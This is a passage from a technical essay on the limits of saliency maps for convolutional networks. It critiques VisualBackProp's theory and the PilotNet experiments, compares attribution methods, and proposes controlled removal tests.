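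Pixel 1 is at the border of the image, and the proof of Lemma 1 sets border neurons aside, but the measures also disagree about interior pixels. On the image (0, 0.5, 0.6, 0), network B has the activations 0.5, 0.6 and 0. The reference measure gives the two middle pixels 0.5 and 0.6, which are also their single effects. VisualBackProp gives them 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.6) = 0.55 and 0.6 × (0.6 + 0) = 0.36 before rescaling. This reverses the order of the two pixels, so the relation between the measures isn't monotonic even in a network this simple.

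Negative weights cause another kind of error. If a single neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-x_2)$ and both pixels are 1, the reference measure gives 2 to pixel 1 and −1 to pixel 2. VisualBackProp gives 1 to both, even though removing pixel 2 would double the output.

### Small kernels do not close the gap

Remark 1 contains the theory's only argument that the two measures should be close. Bojarski and colleagues reason that small kernels leave few paths from each pixel, so the factor $w_e/(a_e+b_e)$ makes only a small difference. They conclude that VisualBackProp approximates the pixels' contributions well when the kernels are small.

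Networks A and B have smaller kernels than the steering network, and no pixel in them has more than two paths. The measures still differ, because the factor doesn't depend on the number of paths. In network A, the factor is ½ on the paths that matter, and in network B it is 1 on one path and 0 on another.

The two measures differ even with the smallest possible kernel. Suppose that every layer has one feature map, a kernel of size 1, a weight of 1 and no bias, so that it passes the image on unchanged. There is then exactly one path per pixel, and the reference measure correctly gives each pixel its own value. VisualBackProp multiplies that value by itself once for every layer. After ten layers, a pixel that is twice as bright as another has a score $2^{11}=2{,}048$ times as high, and after rescaling the dimmer pixel is practically invisible. The ranking is still correct in this case, but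 any threshold for highlighting pixels would give very different results under the two measures.

The steering network also has many paths, although all its kernels are only 3 by 3. Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives nine connections from every feature map in the layer below, and the network has ten such layers with up to 128 maps. Multiplying these numbers gives about $10^{24}$ paths for an average pixel. So the premise of Remark 1 is false for the network Bojarski and colleagues used, and the conclusion wouldn't follow even if the premise were true.

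### In what sense the scores are collaborative

The activations along a path do depend on other pixels, which is the basis for the word "collaboratively". In network A, the first neuron is active only because pixels 1 and 2 are both bright. Removing pixel 2 reduces both the activation and pixel 1's score to zero. So a pixel scores highly only if the neurons it feeds are active, which usually requires suitable values in the surrounding pixels.

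But this dependence is a property of the score and need not reflect anything in the output. Removing pixel 2 in network B also lowers VisualBackProp's score for pixel 1 from 1 to 0, even though pixel 1 has no influence on the output before or after the removal. Pixel 1 had a score of 1 only because pixel 2 activated a neuron whose kernel covers both pixels.

The reference measure does better here. Its score for pixel 1 falls from ½ to 0 in network A and stays at 0 in network B. Someone could learn something about which pixels depend on one another by calculating this measure for many masked versions of an image. But that would be a different procedure, with many maps per image, and Bojarski and colleagues neither define it nor carry it out. Lemma 3, Theorem 1 and both of their definitions concern the score of one pixel on one image. Lemmas 1 and 2 concern the connections between neurons.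 No definition or theorem assigns a value to two pixels jointly or includes a rule for dividing the map into groups.

The theory offers limited support for interpreting the map by region. The reference scores add up to the total activation, so a region with a high combined score has a large share of that activation, at least by LRP's way of dividing credit. This would apply to a VisualBackProp map only if its scores agreed with the reference scores, and there is no proof that they do.

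Bojarski and colleagues kept the claim about sets when they published the method at a robotics conference in 2018, but its wording varies between copies of the abstract. In the copy on Google's research site, they still "theoretically confirm" the claim. In the copy on AMiner, an index of academic papers, they offer "theoretical arguments" and only "confirm" it. There they also write that VisualBackProp determines which elements of the road image most influence PilotNet's steering, which is a claim about regions.

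### What the 2016 experiments add

The theory doesn't settle whether the two measures match, so Bojarski and colleagues turn to experiments, which they say show that VisualBackProp works very well as a measure of contribution. For the main experiment, they used a public set of driving videos from Udacity. They kept the roughly 210,000 centre-camera frames in which the car was moving faster than 5 metres per second, and paired each with the steering wheel angle. They trained on 190,000 frames and tested on the other 20,000.

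The VisualBackProp paper describes two networks trained on different inputs. The second network's input covered about twice as much of the scene vertically, compressed to a similar height. The paper shows the networks' VisualBackProp maps for selected test frames next to maps from LRP. Where shadows fell across the road, the VisualBackProp maps highlighted the lane markings only between the shadows, where they were visible. In the frames with lines running across the road, the first network's map highlighted lane markings, while the second's highlighted other cars.

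That last difference is useful to an engineer, who might want to know that a wider view has taught the network to follow traffic. It is also a claim that an experiment could easily test, by painting out the cars and recording the steering angle. The 2016 paper contains no such test. Its figures give the steering error for each frame, but an error measures how well the network steered and not which pixels it relied on. (In their follow-up paper, Bojarski, Yeres and colleagues did change the images, by shifting the highlighted parts sideways.)

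The other experiments are similar. Bojarski and colleagues trained a smaller network to sort German traffic signs into 43 classes and again compared VisualBackProp's maps side by side with those from LRP. They also computed maps for ResNet-200, a very deep image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, but without LRP maps for comparison. The theorem doesn't cover ResNet-200, because some of its connections skip layers and the proof assumes that each layer feeds only the next. *VisualBackProp for learning using privileged information with CNNs* handles such networks by treating each block of layers as one layer, which is sensible but ignores the paths inside the block.

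The main evidence for VisualBackProp's maps is their similarity to LRP's. Bojarski and colleagues used this similarity to argue that VisualBackProp does the same job in about a twelfth of the time. The speed is an advantage for the debugging tool they wanted, but the similarity is not evidence that the maps identify sets of pixels that act together, because LRP scores single pixels.

The choice of LRP settings may also have made the maps look more alike. Bojarski and colleagues used a version that adds a constant of 100 to the denominator. Bach and colleagues had introduced such a constant to keep the scores from growing without limit, and they note that a large one absorbs most of the relevance. A large constant also changes how the remaining relevance is distributed.

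Suppose two pixels have the values 1 and 2, and the kernel has size 1, a weight of 1 and no bias. Starting from the activations, basic LRP gives the pixels scores of 1 and 2. With the constant of 100 added to the denominator, the scores are 1 × 1/101 and 2 × 2/102, or about 0.010 and 0.039. VisualBackProp gives 1 and 4. After rescaling to a maximum of 1, the dimmer pixel scores 0.5 under basic LRP, but about 0.25 under both of the methods that Bojarski and colleagues compared.

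A constant much larger than the neuron's input makes the denominator almost the same for every neuron. This leaves roughly $w_e a_e$ for each connection, which is VisualBackProp's factor times the weight. How far this explains the similar maps depends on the size of the neurons' inputs, which the paper doesn't report. However, the networks did normalise the values entering each convolutional layer, which tends to keep those values well below 100. A comparison with a small constant would have better tested whether VisualBackProp approximates the reference measure.

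Usable quantitative measures existed, although, as Bojarski and colleagues point out in a footnote, none was standard. *There and Back Again* (2020), a study of saliency methods, lists several evaluations that change image patches in the map's order of importance and record the effect on the output. It credits one of them to the paper that introduced LRP, published more than a year before VisualBackProp. Applying that test to the 20,000 test frames would have shown whether the bright pixels mattered to the steering.

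## Whether one number per pixel can show groups at all

The proof behind VisualBackProp doesn't establish that its map shows groups, but some other method might produce a map that does. Three small networks are enough to test this idea on the Shapley map, in which each pixel's score is its Shapley value:

$$f=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+x_3$$

$$g=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_3-1)+x_2$$

$$h=x_1+x_2+x_3$$

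Suppose all three pixels are 1 and the baseline is 0, so that $f$, $g$ and $h$ all output 3. In $f$, the earlier example, pixels 1 and 2 together have a dividend of 2, and pixel 3 has a dividend of 1. The Shapley value divides the 2 equally between pixels 1 and 2, so the map is (1, 1, 1). The map is the same for $g$, where pixels 1 and 3 form the pair, and for $h$, where no pixels interact.

An engineer with the image, the output and the map sees the same thing for all three networks. Any rule she uses to read groups off the map will be wrong for at least two of them. The grouping reading therefore fails for the Shapley map. The map can't establish the interaction reading either, because $h$ has no interactions.

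### One map for every grouping

Covering one pixel at a time does tell these networks apart. The single effects are (2, 2, 1) for $f$, (2, 1, 2) for $g$ and (1, 1, 1) for $h$. But a fourth pixel is enough to defeat this method too. Compare two networks, again with every pixel at 1:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_4-1)$$

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_3-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+x_4-1)$$

Both output 2. In both, every single effect is 1 and every Shapley value is ½, although the pairs are different.

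No method that ignores how the pixels are numbered can give these two networks different maps. The four pixels in each network have interchangeable roles, so they must all get the same score. The networks differ only in the numbering of pixels 2 and 3, so that score must also be the same in both. There are 10,395 ways to divide twelve patches into six such pairs, and they all produce the same uniform map. This proof doesn't cover VisualBackProp, because its kernels tie each score to a position in the image. But VisualBackProp already failed on networks A and B, giving both the same map even though the two bright pixels interact in only one of them.

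The problem is even worse for the Shapley map. For any map of twelve patches, the 4,083 dividends of sets with two or more patches can take any values. The single-patch dividends can then compensate, because each counts in full towards its own patch's score and no other. One Shapley map is therefore compatible with every possible pattern of interactions. Knowing the output doesn't narrow this down, since the scores always add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Trained networks surely don't produce every pattern equally often, but the map can't show which patterns are likely, so that information has to come from elsewhere.

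An array with one number per pixel can show groups if the numbers are labels, such as 1 for every pixel of the front wheel and 2 for every pixel of the back wheel. Image-segmentation programs produce arrays like this. Such an array isn't a saliency map, because its numbers identify groups rather than measure importance. A single label per pixel can't show overlapping groups, as when pixel 1 interacts with pixel 2 in one neuron and with pixel 3 in another.

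### What a pixel's score contains

A general formula by Deng and colleagues explains where the groups get lost. They prove that fourteen saliency methods all give pixel $i$ a score of the form

$$a_i=\sum_{j}\lambda_{i,j}\,w(\{j\})+\sum_{|S|\ge 2}\lambda_{i,S}\,w(S)$$

Here $w(\{j\})$ is the dividend of a single pixel, which they call its independent effect, and $w(S)$ is the dividend of a larger set, which they call an interaction effect. The weights $\lambda$ determine how much of each effect goes into the score of pixel $i$.

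The proof expands the network's output as a Taylor series around the baseline. Each term is a constant times a product such as $(x_{\text{eye}}-b_{\text{eye}})^2(x_{\text{nose}}-b_{\text{nose}})$, where $b$ is the baseline value. A term is zero whenever any pixel in it is at its baseline value. The dividend of $S$ is the sum of all the terms that contain exactly the pixels in $S$. ReLU has no Taylor series at its kink, so Deng and colleagues use a smooth approximation to it.

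Almost any score would fit this formula if the weights could be chosen freely, so the useful part of the result is the specific weights each method applies. The table lists these weights for five methods, along with the scores for the study example, $3x_{\text{book}}+2x_{\text{desk}}x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$, when all three objects are present and the output is 5. The first three methods give a pixel's own independent effect a weight of 1, while the last two use only the first-order part of that effect.

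| Method | Weight on the effect of a set of $t$ pixels | Book | Desk, lamp (each) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | $1/t$ | 3⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |
| Single occlusion | 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | The pixel's share of the exponents in each term | 3⅔ | ⅔ | 5 |
| Gradient×Input | 0, according to the theorem | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| LRP with the bias in the denominator | 0, according to the theorem | 5 | 2 | 9 |

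Integrated Gradients averages a pixel's gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the image, and multiplies the average by the pixel's distance from its baseline value. With a baseline of 0, it gives pixels 1 and 3 two fifths each of the term $x_1^2x_2x_3^2$, and pixel 2 one fifth. The Shapley value gives each pixel a third. In the study example all the exponents are 1, so the two methods agree.

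The last two rows look contradictory. According to the theorem, Gradient×Input gives a pixel only part of its independent effect. The desk has no independent effect, yet it scores 2, because the gradient for the desk is $2x_{\text{lamp}}x_{\text{book}}$ and both of the other objects are present. The cause is a change of reference point in the proof. Deng and colleagues define independent effects by expanding around the baseline, but their proof for Gradient×Input expands around the image, where the slope already depends on the other objects. So Gradient×Input scores can contain joint effects after all. The same goes for LRP with the bias in the denominator, which is equivalent to Gradient×Input in a ReLU network. (The scores in its row are for $3x_{\text{book}}+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_{\text{book}}+x_{\text{desk}}+x_{\text{lamp}}-2)$, which has the same output for every combination of objects.)

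Deng and colleagues use the weights to judge the methods by three principles. A method should leave almost none of the output unexplained. It should give no part of an effect to a pixel outside the set that produces it. And the shares of each effect should add up to the whole effect. Six of the fourteen methods pass:

- the Shapley value
- Integrated Gradients
- Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines
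- DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel and Deep SHAP, which pass differences from a baseline back through the layers

For the last three, the proof covers only a single step from one layer to the layer before it.

Single occlusion fails because it double-counts interactions. Occluding whole patches does the same, and it also gives each pixel the effects of its neighbours in the patch. Gradient×Input fails because it leaves out the higher-order terms. Its scores add up to 9 when the output is 5, which is hard to reconcile with Deng and colleagues' claim that it assigns complete shares.

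Even a method that passes all three principles can't show groups. The Shapley value gives the desk ⅔, all of it from the desk's share of a joint effect with the lamp and the book. It would also give the desk ⅔ in a network that computes $3⅔\,x_{\text{book}}+⅔\,x_{\text{desk}}+⅔\,x_{\text{lamp}}$, which has no interactions. A pixel's score can therefore include joint effects without identifying the other pixels involved. The principles ensure that each effect is assigned to the right pixels in the right amounts, but the method then combines each pixel's shares into one number.

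### An impossibility theorem about biases

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) proves that no saliency map can in general have both completeness and weak dependence. This theorem may not settle whether one number per pixel can show groups.

Both properties refer to the linear pieces of a network. A ReLU network divides the space of possible images into regions, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. A map has weak dependence if it is the same for every image in a region and depends only on that region's weights and constant. It is complete if a fixed formula can recover the network's output from the map and the image. (A second version recovers the difference from a baseline output.)

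The proof uses the fact that, for an image with $D$ pixels, the linear function in each region has $D$ weights and one constant, while the map has only $D$ numbers. Two different linear functions must therefore share a map. These functions have different outputs for some image in the region, and no formula can recover both outputs from the same map and image. With one pixel, for example, the functions $2x+1$ and $2x+3$ both have a weight of 2. If the map shows this weight, it is 2 for both, but at $x=1$ the outputs are 3 and 5. The proof also has to assume that the map varies continuously with the weights and the constant, because otherwise a single real number could encode two others by alternating their digits.

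Integrated Gradients is complete, so it can't have weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function of two pixels that equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both are at most 1, and $3x_1+x_2$ when both are greater than 1. With a baseline of 0, the scores are (10, 6) at the point (4, 4) but (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5). The second pixel therefore seems more important at (1.5, 1.5), although the output at both points is three times as sensitive to the first.

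This limitation of saliency maps comes from the constant, not from interactions. The theorem applies to linear functions such as $2x+1$, which have no interactions, but not to ReLU networks without biases, which can have them. In those networks the gradient has both properties, because multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding the results gives exactly the output.

One such network computes $\min(x_1,x_2)$, which equals $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. At (1, 0.5) the output is 0.5 and the gradient is (0, 1). The gradient map is complete and has weak dependence, but it gives pixel 1 a score of zero. Removing that pixel takes the output to zero. So a map can have both properties in the theorem and still miss one of two interacting pixels. The case against the grouping reading has to rely on examples like $f$, $g$ and $h$.

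### How wrong a sum of pixel scores must be

Another way to judge a per-pixel map is to add up the scores of a set and compare the sum with the set's actual effect. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study this for models whose prediction is a sum of separate contributions. In the notation used so far, they define two errors for a set $S$:

$$\text{insertion error}=\Big|\,v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}a_i\,\Big|$$

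$$\text{deletion error}=\Big|\,v(N)-v(N\setminus S)-\sum_{i\in S}a_i\,\Big|$$

They then add up each error over all possible sets.

Suppose a network multiplies $d$ pixels together, all with the value 1 (You et al. call this a monomial). Removing any of the pixels lowers the output from 1 to 0, so every nonempty set has the same joint effect of 1. But the sum of scores grows with the size of the set. With four pixels, scoring each one ½ gives the smallest total error. The sum is then right for removing two pixels, wrong by ½ for removing one or three, and wrong by 1 for removing all four. The total error over the 16 sets is 5.

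You et al. prove a lower bound on the total deletion error for such products, using a linear program, which minimises a sum under linear constraints. The total insertion error can be small for a single product, because scores of zero are wrong only for the full set, so they prove the insertion bound for a binomial, which is a sum of two products. The pixels are split into three equal parts. One product multiplies the pixels in parts 1 and 2, and the other multiplies those in parts 2 and 3.

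These theorems don't establish how fast the errors grow. You et al. solved the linear programs for 2 to 20 pixels, fitted exponential curves to the results, and conjectured that the growth is exponential. In the fitted curves, each additional pixel multiplies the main term by about 1.94 for deletion and 1.22 for insertion. But each additional pixel doubles the number of sets, so the average error per set falls.

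For the single product, the smallest total deletion error has an exact formula. Swapping pixels makes no difference to the problem and the total error is a convex function of the scores, so equal scores are as good as any others. When $d$ is even, a score of $2/d$ is optimal and the total is $\binom{d}{d/2}-1$. This does grow exponentially, so the conjecture is true at least for deletion with an even number of pixels. The average, however, shrinks roughly as $0.8/\sqrt{d}$:

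| Pixels | Sets | Smallest total deletion error | Average per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,755 | 0.18 |

For the binomial, the average falls much faster. A map of zeros has a total insertion error of $2\cdot 2^{d/3}$, which for 18 pixels is 128 over 262,144 sets, or about 0.0005 per set. (The published curve seems to have a sign error in its constant, 4.778. With six pixels it gives about 17, but a map of zeros already achieves 8. With −4.778 the curve gives 7.7.)

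But a map of zeros is useless. It is right for nearly every set only because nearly every set is missing at least one pixel from each product and so has an output of zero. For the full image, it predicts 0 instead of 2. So neither a large total error nor a small average error is informative on its own. The theorems do prove that, in these examples, no choice of pixel scores can add up to the right effect for every set. You et al. also conclude that per-feature models are "fundamentally incapable of modeling high-dimensional data", but the growth of the total error doesn't justify that.

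Scoring groups instead of single pixels solves the problem. The product needs only one group, containing all the pixels, with a score of 1 that is lost when any member is missing. The binomial needs two groups. You et al. prove that a polynomial never needs more groups than it has terms. This amounts to the earlier identity for dividends and has the same drawback, because a polynomial in $d$ pixels can need a group for almost every one of the $2^d$ sets.

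### When neighbouring pixels form the group

A defender of saliency maps could reply that all these examples are artificial. In photographs, pixels that belong together usually lie together, so a bright patch might be a good guide to a group even if the scores alone are not. An example from Srinivas and Fleuret gives this some support. Removing any one pixel leaves a bicycle recognisable, but removing all the pixels of a wheel or the drive chain makes it much harder to recognise. The small kernels of a convolutional network also favour nearby pixels.

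The reply amounts to a rule that adjacent bright pixels form a group. Suppose an image is a row of six pixels, (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1). The rule puts pixels 1 and 2 in one group and pixels 5 and 6 in another. This is right for the network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_5+x_6-1)$ but wrong for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_5-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+x_6-1)$, where each bright pixel interacts with one on the other side of the gap. Both networks have the same Shapley map, (½, ½, 0, 0, ½, ½).

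Groups of separated pixels are common where engineers would want to use the maps. The two wheels of a bicycle have a gap between them, and so do two lane lines that can substitute for each other. The steering network's fully connected layers can easily combine such distant pixels. The rule can also count pixels as a group when they don't interact, as with the connected patch of snow in the ski photograph.

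So the rule is useful only for networks in which someone has shown that interactions mostly stay within patches. The map then shows which of those patches matter to the output, which would help an engineer, but the information about grouping would come from the rule.

### Outputs that assign scores to sets

Some methods keep information that a saliency map discards. Srinivas and Fleuret give scores to neurons as well as pixels. For a ReLU network with biases $b_k$, they prove that

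$$f(x)=\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}+\sum_k b_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

The gradients and bias terms together satisfy completeness and weak dependence, which is possible because there are now more numbers than pixels. At (1, 1, 1), the network $f=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+x_3$ has pixel terms of 2, 2 and 1, and a bias term of −2 for its one ReLU neuron. These terms add up to 3, the network's output.

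A neuron's score corresponds to the set of pixels that feed the neuron. In a convolutional layer, each filter has a map of scores, and each position in the map corresponds to a window of the image. The neuron scores don't always account for interactions between input features, although Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that they do. For example, the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+1)$ has a bias term of 1 at (1, 1), even though its two pixels don't interact there when the baseline is 0. Conversely, the pixels in $\min(x_1,x_2)$ do interact, but the function has no bias terms.

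For display, Srinivas and Fleuret combine the pixel and neuron scores into a single map, FullGrad, which again gives one number per pixel. On VGG-16, an image classifier with 16 weight layers, blackening the pixels that FullGrad scored lowest changed the output less than blackening those scored lowest by any of the four other methods they tested. In a separate test on small photographs, they removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained a network on what was left, and accuracy fell furthest with FullGrad. Both results support only the region reading.

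*Sum-of-Parts*, by You and colleagues, instead builds the groups into the model. The method starts from an existing network and leaves its weights unchanged. A trained component selects up to 20 groups, each containing the 20 percent of image patches that score highest for that group. The network makes a prediction from each group with all other patches masked. A second trained component gives each group a weight, and the final prediction is the weighted sum. Training needs the correct answers but no examples of groups.

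On ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects, the model's error rate was 26.7 percent. The best of the fourteen alternatives had 30.6 percent, but the original network had only 9.7 percent. The overlap between groups and outlined objects was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 for the next best method. You et al. also checked whether the shapes of the groups alone were enough to classify the image. A separate network given only the masks was right 0.1 percent of the time, which is no better than chance.

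These groups explain the new model, not the original network, which is a serious drawback for an engineer who wants to debug an existing network. The pixels in a group also needn't interact, because the 20 percent size is a setting and the network may just add up the evidence within a group. The groups aren't independent of one another either. The components that choose and weight them respond to the image, so changing a patch in one group can alter the weight of another.

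*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) tracks walks through an existing network. A walk is a route from the input to the output that passes through one neuron in each layer. Its relevance is the product of the LRP shares along it, and the relevances of all walks sum to 1. The joint relevance of neurons in different layers is the total relevance of the walks that pass through all of them. An ordinary LRP map adds up all the walks from each pixel, so it does not show which neurons they passed through.

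Joint relevance can distinguish $f$ from $g$. In both networks, the ReLU neuron contributes 2 of the total output of 3, so its relevance is ⅔, which is split equally between its two pixels. The remaining pixel gets the other ⅓, so the LRP map is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) for both networks. But the joint relevance of pixel 2 and the ReLU neuron is ⅓ in $f$ and 0 in $g$.

It doesn't show whether the pixels that meet in a neuron interact there. When the pixels aren't negative, the plain sum $h$ can be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+x_3$. Its ReLU neuron then supplies 2 of the 3, as in $f$, and every walk has the same relevance as in $f$. Pixels 1 and 2 interact in $f$ only because of the bias, which the shares leave out. For several pixels in the input layer, joint relevance is the sum of their separate scores, so it adds nothing to the map.

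To test joint relevance, Xiong and colleagues removed sets of neurons from two layers, first separately and then together, and calculated the interaction between the sets with the same formula as $I(i,j)$. They extended the formula to three layers for one test. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and the measured interactions, first in a small network for handwritten digits and then in VGG-16. The LRP scores are sums of the separate relevances.

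| Scores | Digits, two layers | Digits, three layers | VGG-16, channels | VGG-16, clusters of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint relevance | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| LRP | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Joint effect of removal | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Activation | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

Joint relevance was clearly better in the first three tests, but only slightly better for clusters in VGG-16. The comparison also favours joint relevance, because none of the other scores is designed to measure interactions. The neurons always came from different layers, so these correlations don't show how well the method would predict an interaction between two parts of an image.

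## Test whether the highlighted region matters as a whole

A saliency map with one number per pixel can't show which pixels act together. The highlighted pixels may still act as a group, but testing this requires changing the image and running the network again, as VisualBackProp's developers did in 2017.

### The PilotNet shift experiment

Bojarski and colleagues tested whether the objects their method highlights control PilotNet's steering. PilotNet has five convolutional and three fully connected layers, and it outputs the inverse of the turning radius. They divided the road image into two parts. Class 1 contained every pixel whose saliency exceeded a threshold, plus a 30-pixel margin around them. They added the margin because neurons in deeper layers respond to larger areas of the image, and they chose its width empirically. Class 2 contained the rest.

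They then shifted Class 1 by various distances while Class 2 stayed in place, and recorded the steering output for each distance. Next they shifted Class 2 alone, and then the whole image. Shifting Class 1 changed the steering linearly, and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting Class 2 had a much smaller effect. They concluded that their method finds the regions that matter most for steering. NVIDIA's *Explaining How End-to-End Deep Learning Steers a Self-Driving Car*, a company blog post, repeats the design and the plots but adds no controls.

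The PilotNet test gives good evidence for the region reading, much better than judging maps by eye, because it changes the image and measures how the network's output changes. However, it can't support the interaction reading, because a network that only adds up separate contributions from each pixel can pass it perfectly. For example, suppose a network takes a row of nine pixels, multiplies each pixel's brightness by its column number and adds up the results. If two lane lines appear as pixels of brightness 1 in columns 3 and 7, and everything else is 0, the output is 3 + 7 = 10. Shifting the lines one column to the right gives 4 + 8 = 12, and shifting them two columns gives 5 + 9 = 14. Shifting the whole row has the same effect, and shifting only the dark background changes nothing.

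A second network could compute the same sum when it detects both lines and output 0 otherwise. It would respond to all three kinds of shift exactly as the first network does. With a baseline of 0, though, the interaction of the two lines is 3 + 7 − 10 = 0 in the first network and 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 in the second.

### Controls the experiment lacked

The region reading itself would be more secure with four further comparisons.

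One comparison is with other regions of the same area. The margin turns a line one pixel wide into a band 61 pixels wide, so Class 1 may have covered much of the road, and any large piece of road might have affected the steering. Bojarski and colleagues don't report the area of Class 1 or the threshold.

The regions should also have equal contrast. Shifting a white line changes many pixel values, but shifting a patch of uniform asphalt changes almost none, so some of the difference between the two classes could come from how much each shift altered the image. A sideways shift also barely alters a line that runs across the road, so it is a poor test of whether the network ignores such lines.

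Other saliency methods might have passed too. The LRP maps in the 2016 paper looked very similar to those from VisualBackProp, and a margin of 30 pixels would hide many of the remaining differences. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, would also pick out lane markings and the outlines of cars.

Finally, shifting part of an image creates artificial edges where the moved part meets the rest and leaves gaps to fill. This is probably the least serious problem, since shifting the background creates similar edges but had much less effect.

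### A removal test with controls

An engineer can now test the region reading more directly by removing the highlighted set $H$ and comparing the result with suitable controls:

1. Choose the threshold, the baselines and the test images before looking at any results. A fixed share of the area, such as the brightest 5 percent, is better than a fixed saliency value, because VisualBackProp rescales every map separately.
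2. Remove $H$ and record the size of the change, $|v(N)-v(N\setminus H)|$. The absolute value matters for steering, because a swing to the left in one image would otherwise cancel a swing to the right in another.
3. Keep only $H$, remove everything else, and record $v(H)$.
4. Repeat both measurements with random connected sets of the same area. Moving the outline of $H$ elsewhere in the image gives a control with the same shape as well.
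5. Repeat them with the strongest edges in the image and with the map from another saliency method, again at the same area.
6. For each image, calculate the share of random sets that change the output at least as much as $H$ does, and report how this share varies over all the images.

If removing $H$ from one image changes the steering by 4 degrees, and removing only 3 of 99 random sets changes it by at least that much, $H$ has a larger effect on that image's steering than the other 96 sets. An average over images could hide many images where removing $H$ has no more effect than expected by chance. To control for contrast, the engineer can choose random sets whose removal changes the pixel values by a similar total, $\sum_i|x_i-b_i|$, where $b_i$ is the baseline value.

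Steps 2 and 3 correspond to the measures that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026), for example, fixes thresholds by area. It divides each image into 196 patches and masks them by saliency rank in steps of 5 percent.

The random sets need to be connected, because any compact highlighted set will tend to look important when compared with scattered pixels, even if the map is wrong. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing half of every image in a collection of bird photographs. One removed random single pixels and the other removed a random rectangle, and neither used any information about a network. Networks trained on the remaining pixels classified 71 percent of the test photographs correctly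 after the first kind of removal and only 28 percent after the second. Removing a rectangle did more harm because neighbouring pixels can stand in for a single missing pixel but not for a whole missing region.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A single threshold tests a single set. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed testing every threshold in turn. If $H_k$ is the set of the $k$ pixels with the highest saliency, the two curves are

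$$\text{deletion: } v(N\setminus H_k)\qquad\text{insertion: } v(H_k)\qquad k=0,1,\ldots,d$$

where $d$ is the number of pixels. The deletion curve starts at the full image and should fall quickly, so a small area under it counts as good. The insertion curve starts at the baseline image and should rise quickly, so a large area counts as good. Each area is the average height of the curve.

These areas don't show whether a map keeps interacting pixels together, and they can even reward a map for separating them. In the earlier example $f=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)+x_3$, pixels 1 and 2 have an effect only together. In $q=2\min(x_1+x_2,1)+x_3$, either of them is enough. With all pixels at 1 and a baseline of 0, both networks output 3, and the areas depend on the order in which a map ranks the pixels:

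| Ranking | $f$, deletion | $f$, insertion | $q$, deletion | $q$, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.83 | 1.83 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 2.17 | 2.17 |

For $f$, the ranking that puts pixel 3 between the two members of the pair gets the best deletion score, because removing pixel 1 already eliminates the pair's effect and removing pixel 2 next would achieve nothing. The same ranking gets the worst insertion score, because pixel 1 adds nothing until pixel 2 is inserted. For $q$, the results are reversed. A good score on either curve is therefore no evidence that pixels ranked next to each other act together.

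On photographs, maps often rank differently on insertion and deletion. Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared eight saliency methods using ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs. RISE, which averages many random masks weighted by the network's output, ranked first on insertion and sixth on deletion. Integrated Gradients ranked first on deletion and seventh on insertion. The researchers attribute this to the form of the maps, since Integrated Gradients highlights scattered pixels and RISE highlights smooth areas. When they blurred the Integrated Gradients maps, insertion improved from 0.50 to 0.55 and deletion worsened from 0.059 to 0.134. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) describes the same trade-off and prefers deletion because its first steps stay close to the original image.

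Vandersmissen and Oramas also report strong negative correlations between the two scores and conclude that the measures define a good map in opposite ways. This evidence is weaker because they calculated the correlations separately for each method, across images, and an image that the network classifies confidently tends to have a large area under both curves.

### Sensitivity-n

Another measure uses the actual scores and not just their order. *Sensitivity-n*, which *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* introduced, requires the scores of any $n$ pixels to add up to their joint effect. No method in that paper satisfies this for every $n$ unless the network is linear, so in practice researchers measure a correlation over random sets of $n$ pixels:

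$$\rho_n=\operatorname{corr}_{|S|=n}\Big(\sum_{i\in S}a_i,\;\; v(N)-v(N\setminus S)\Big)$$

The original study used 100 random sets for each value of $n$ and averaged the correlation over about 1,000 inputs. For the network $f$ there are only three sets of two pixels:

| Pixels removed | Joint effect | Sum of single effects | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
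| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

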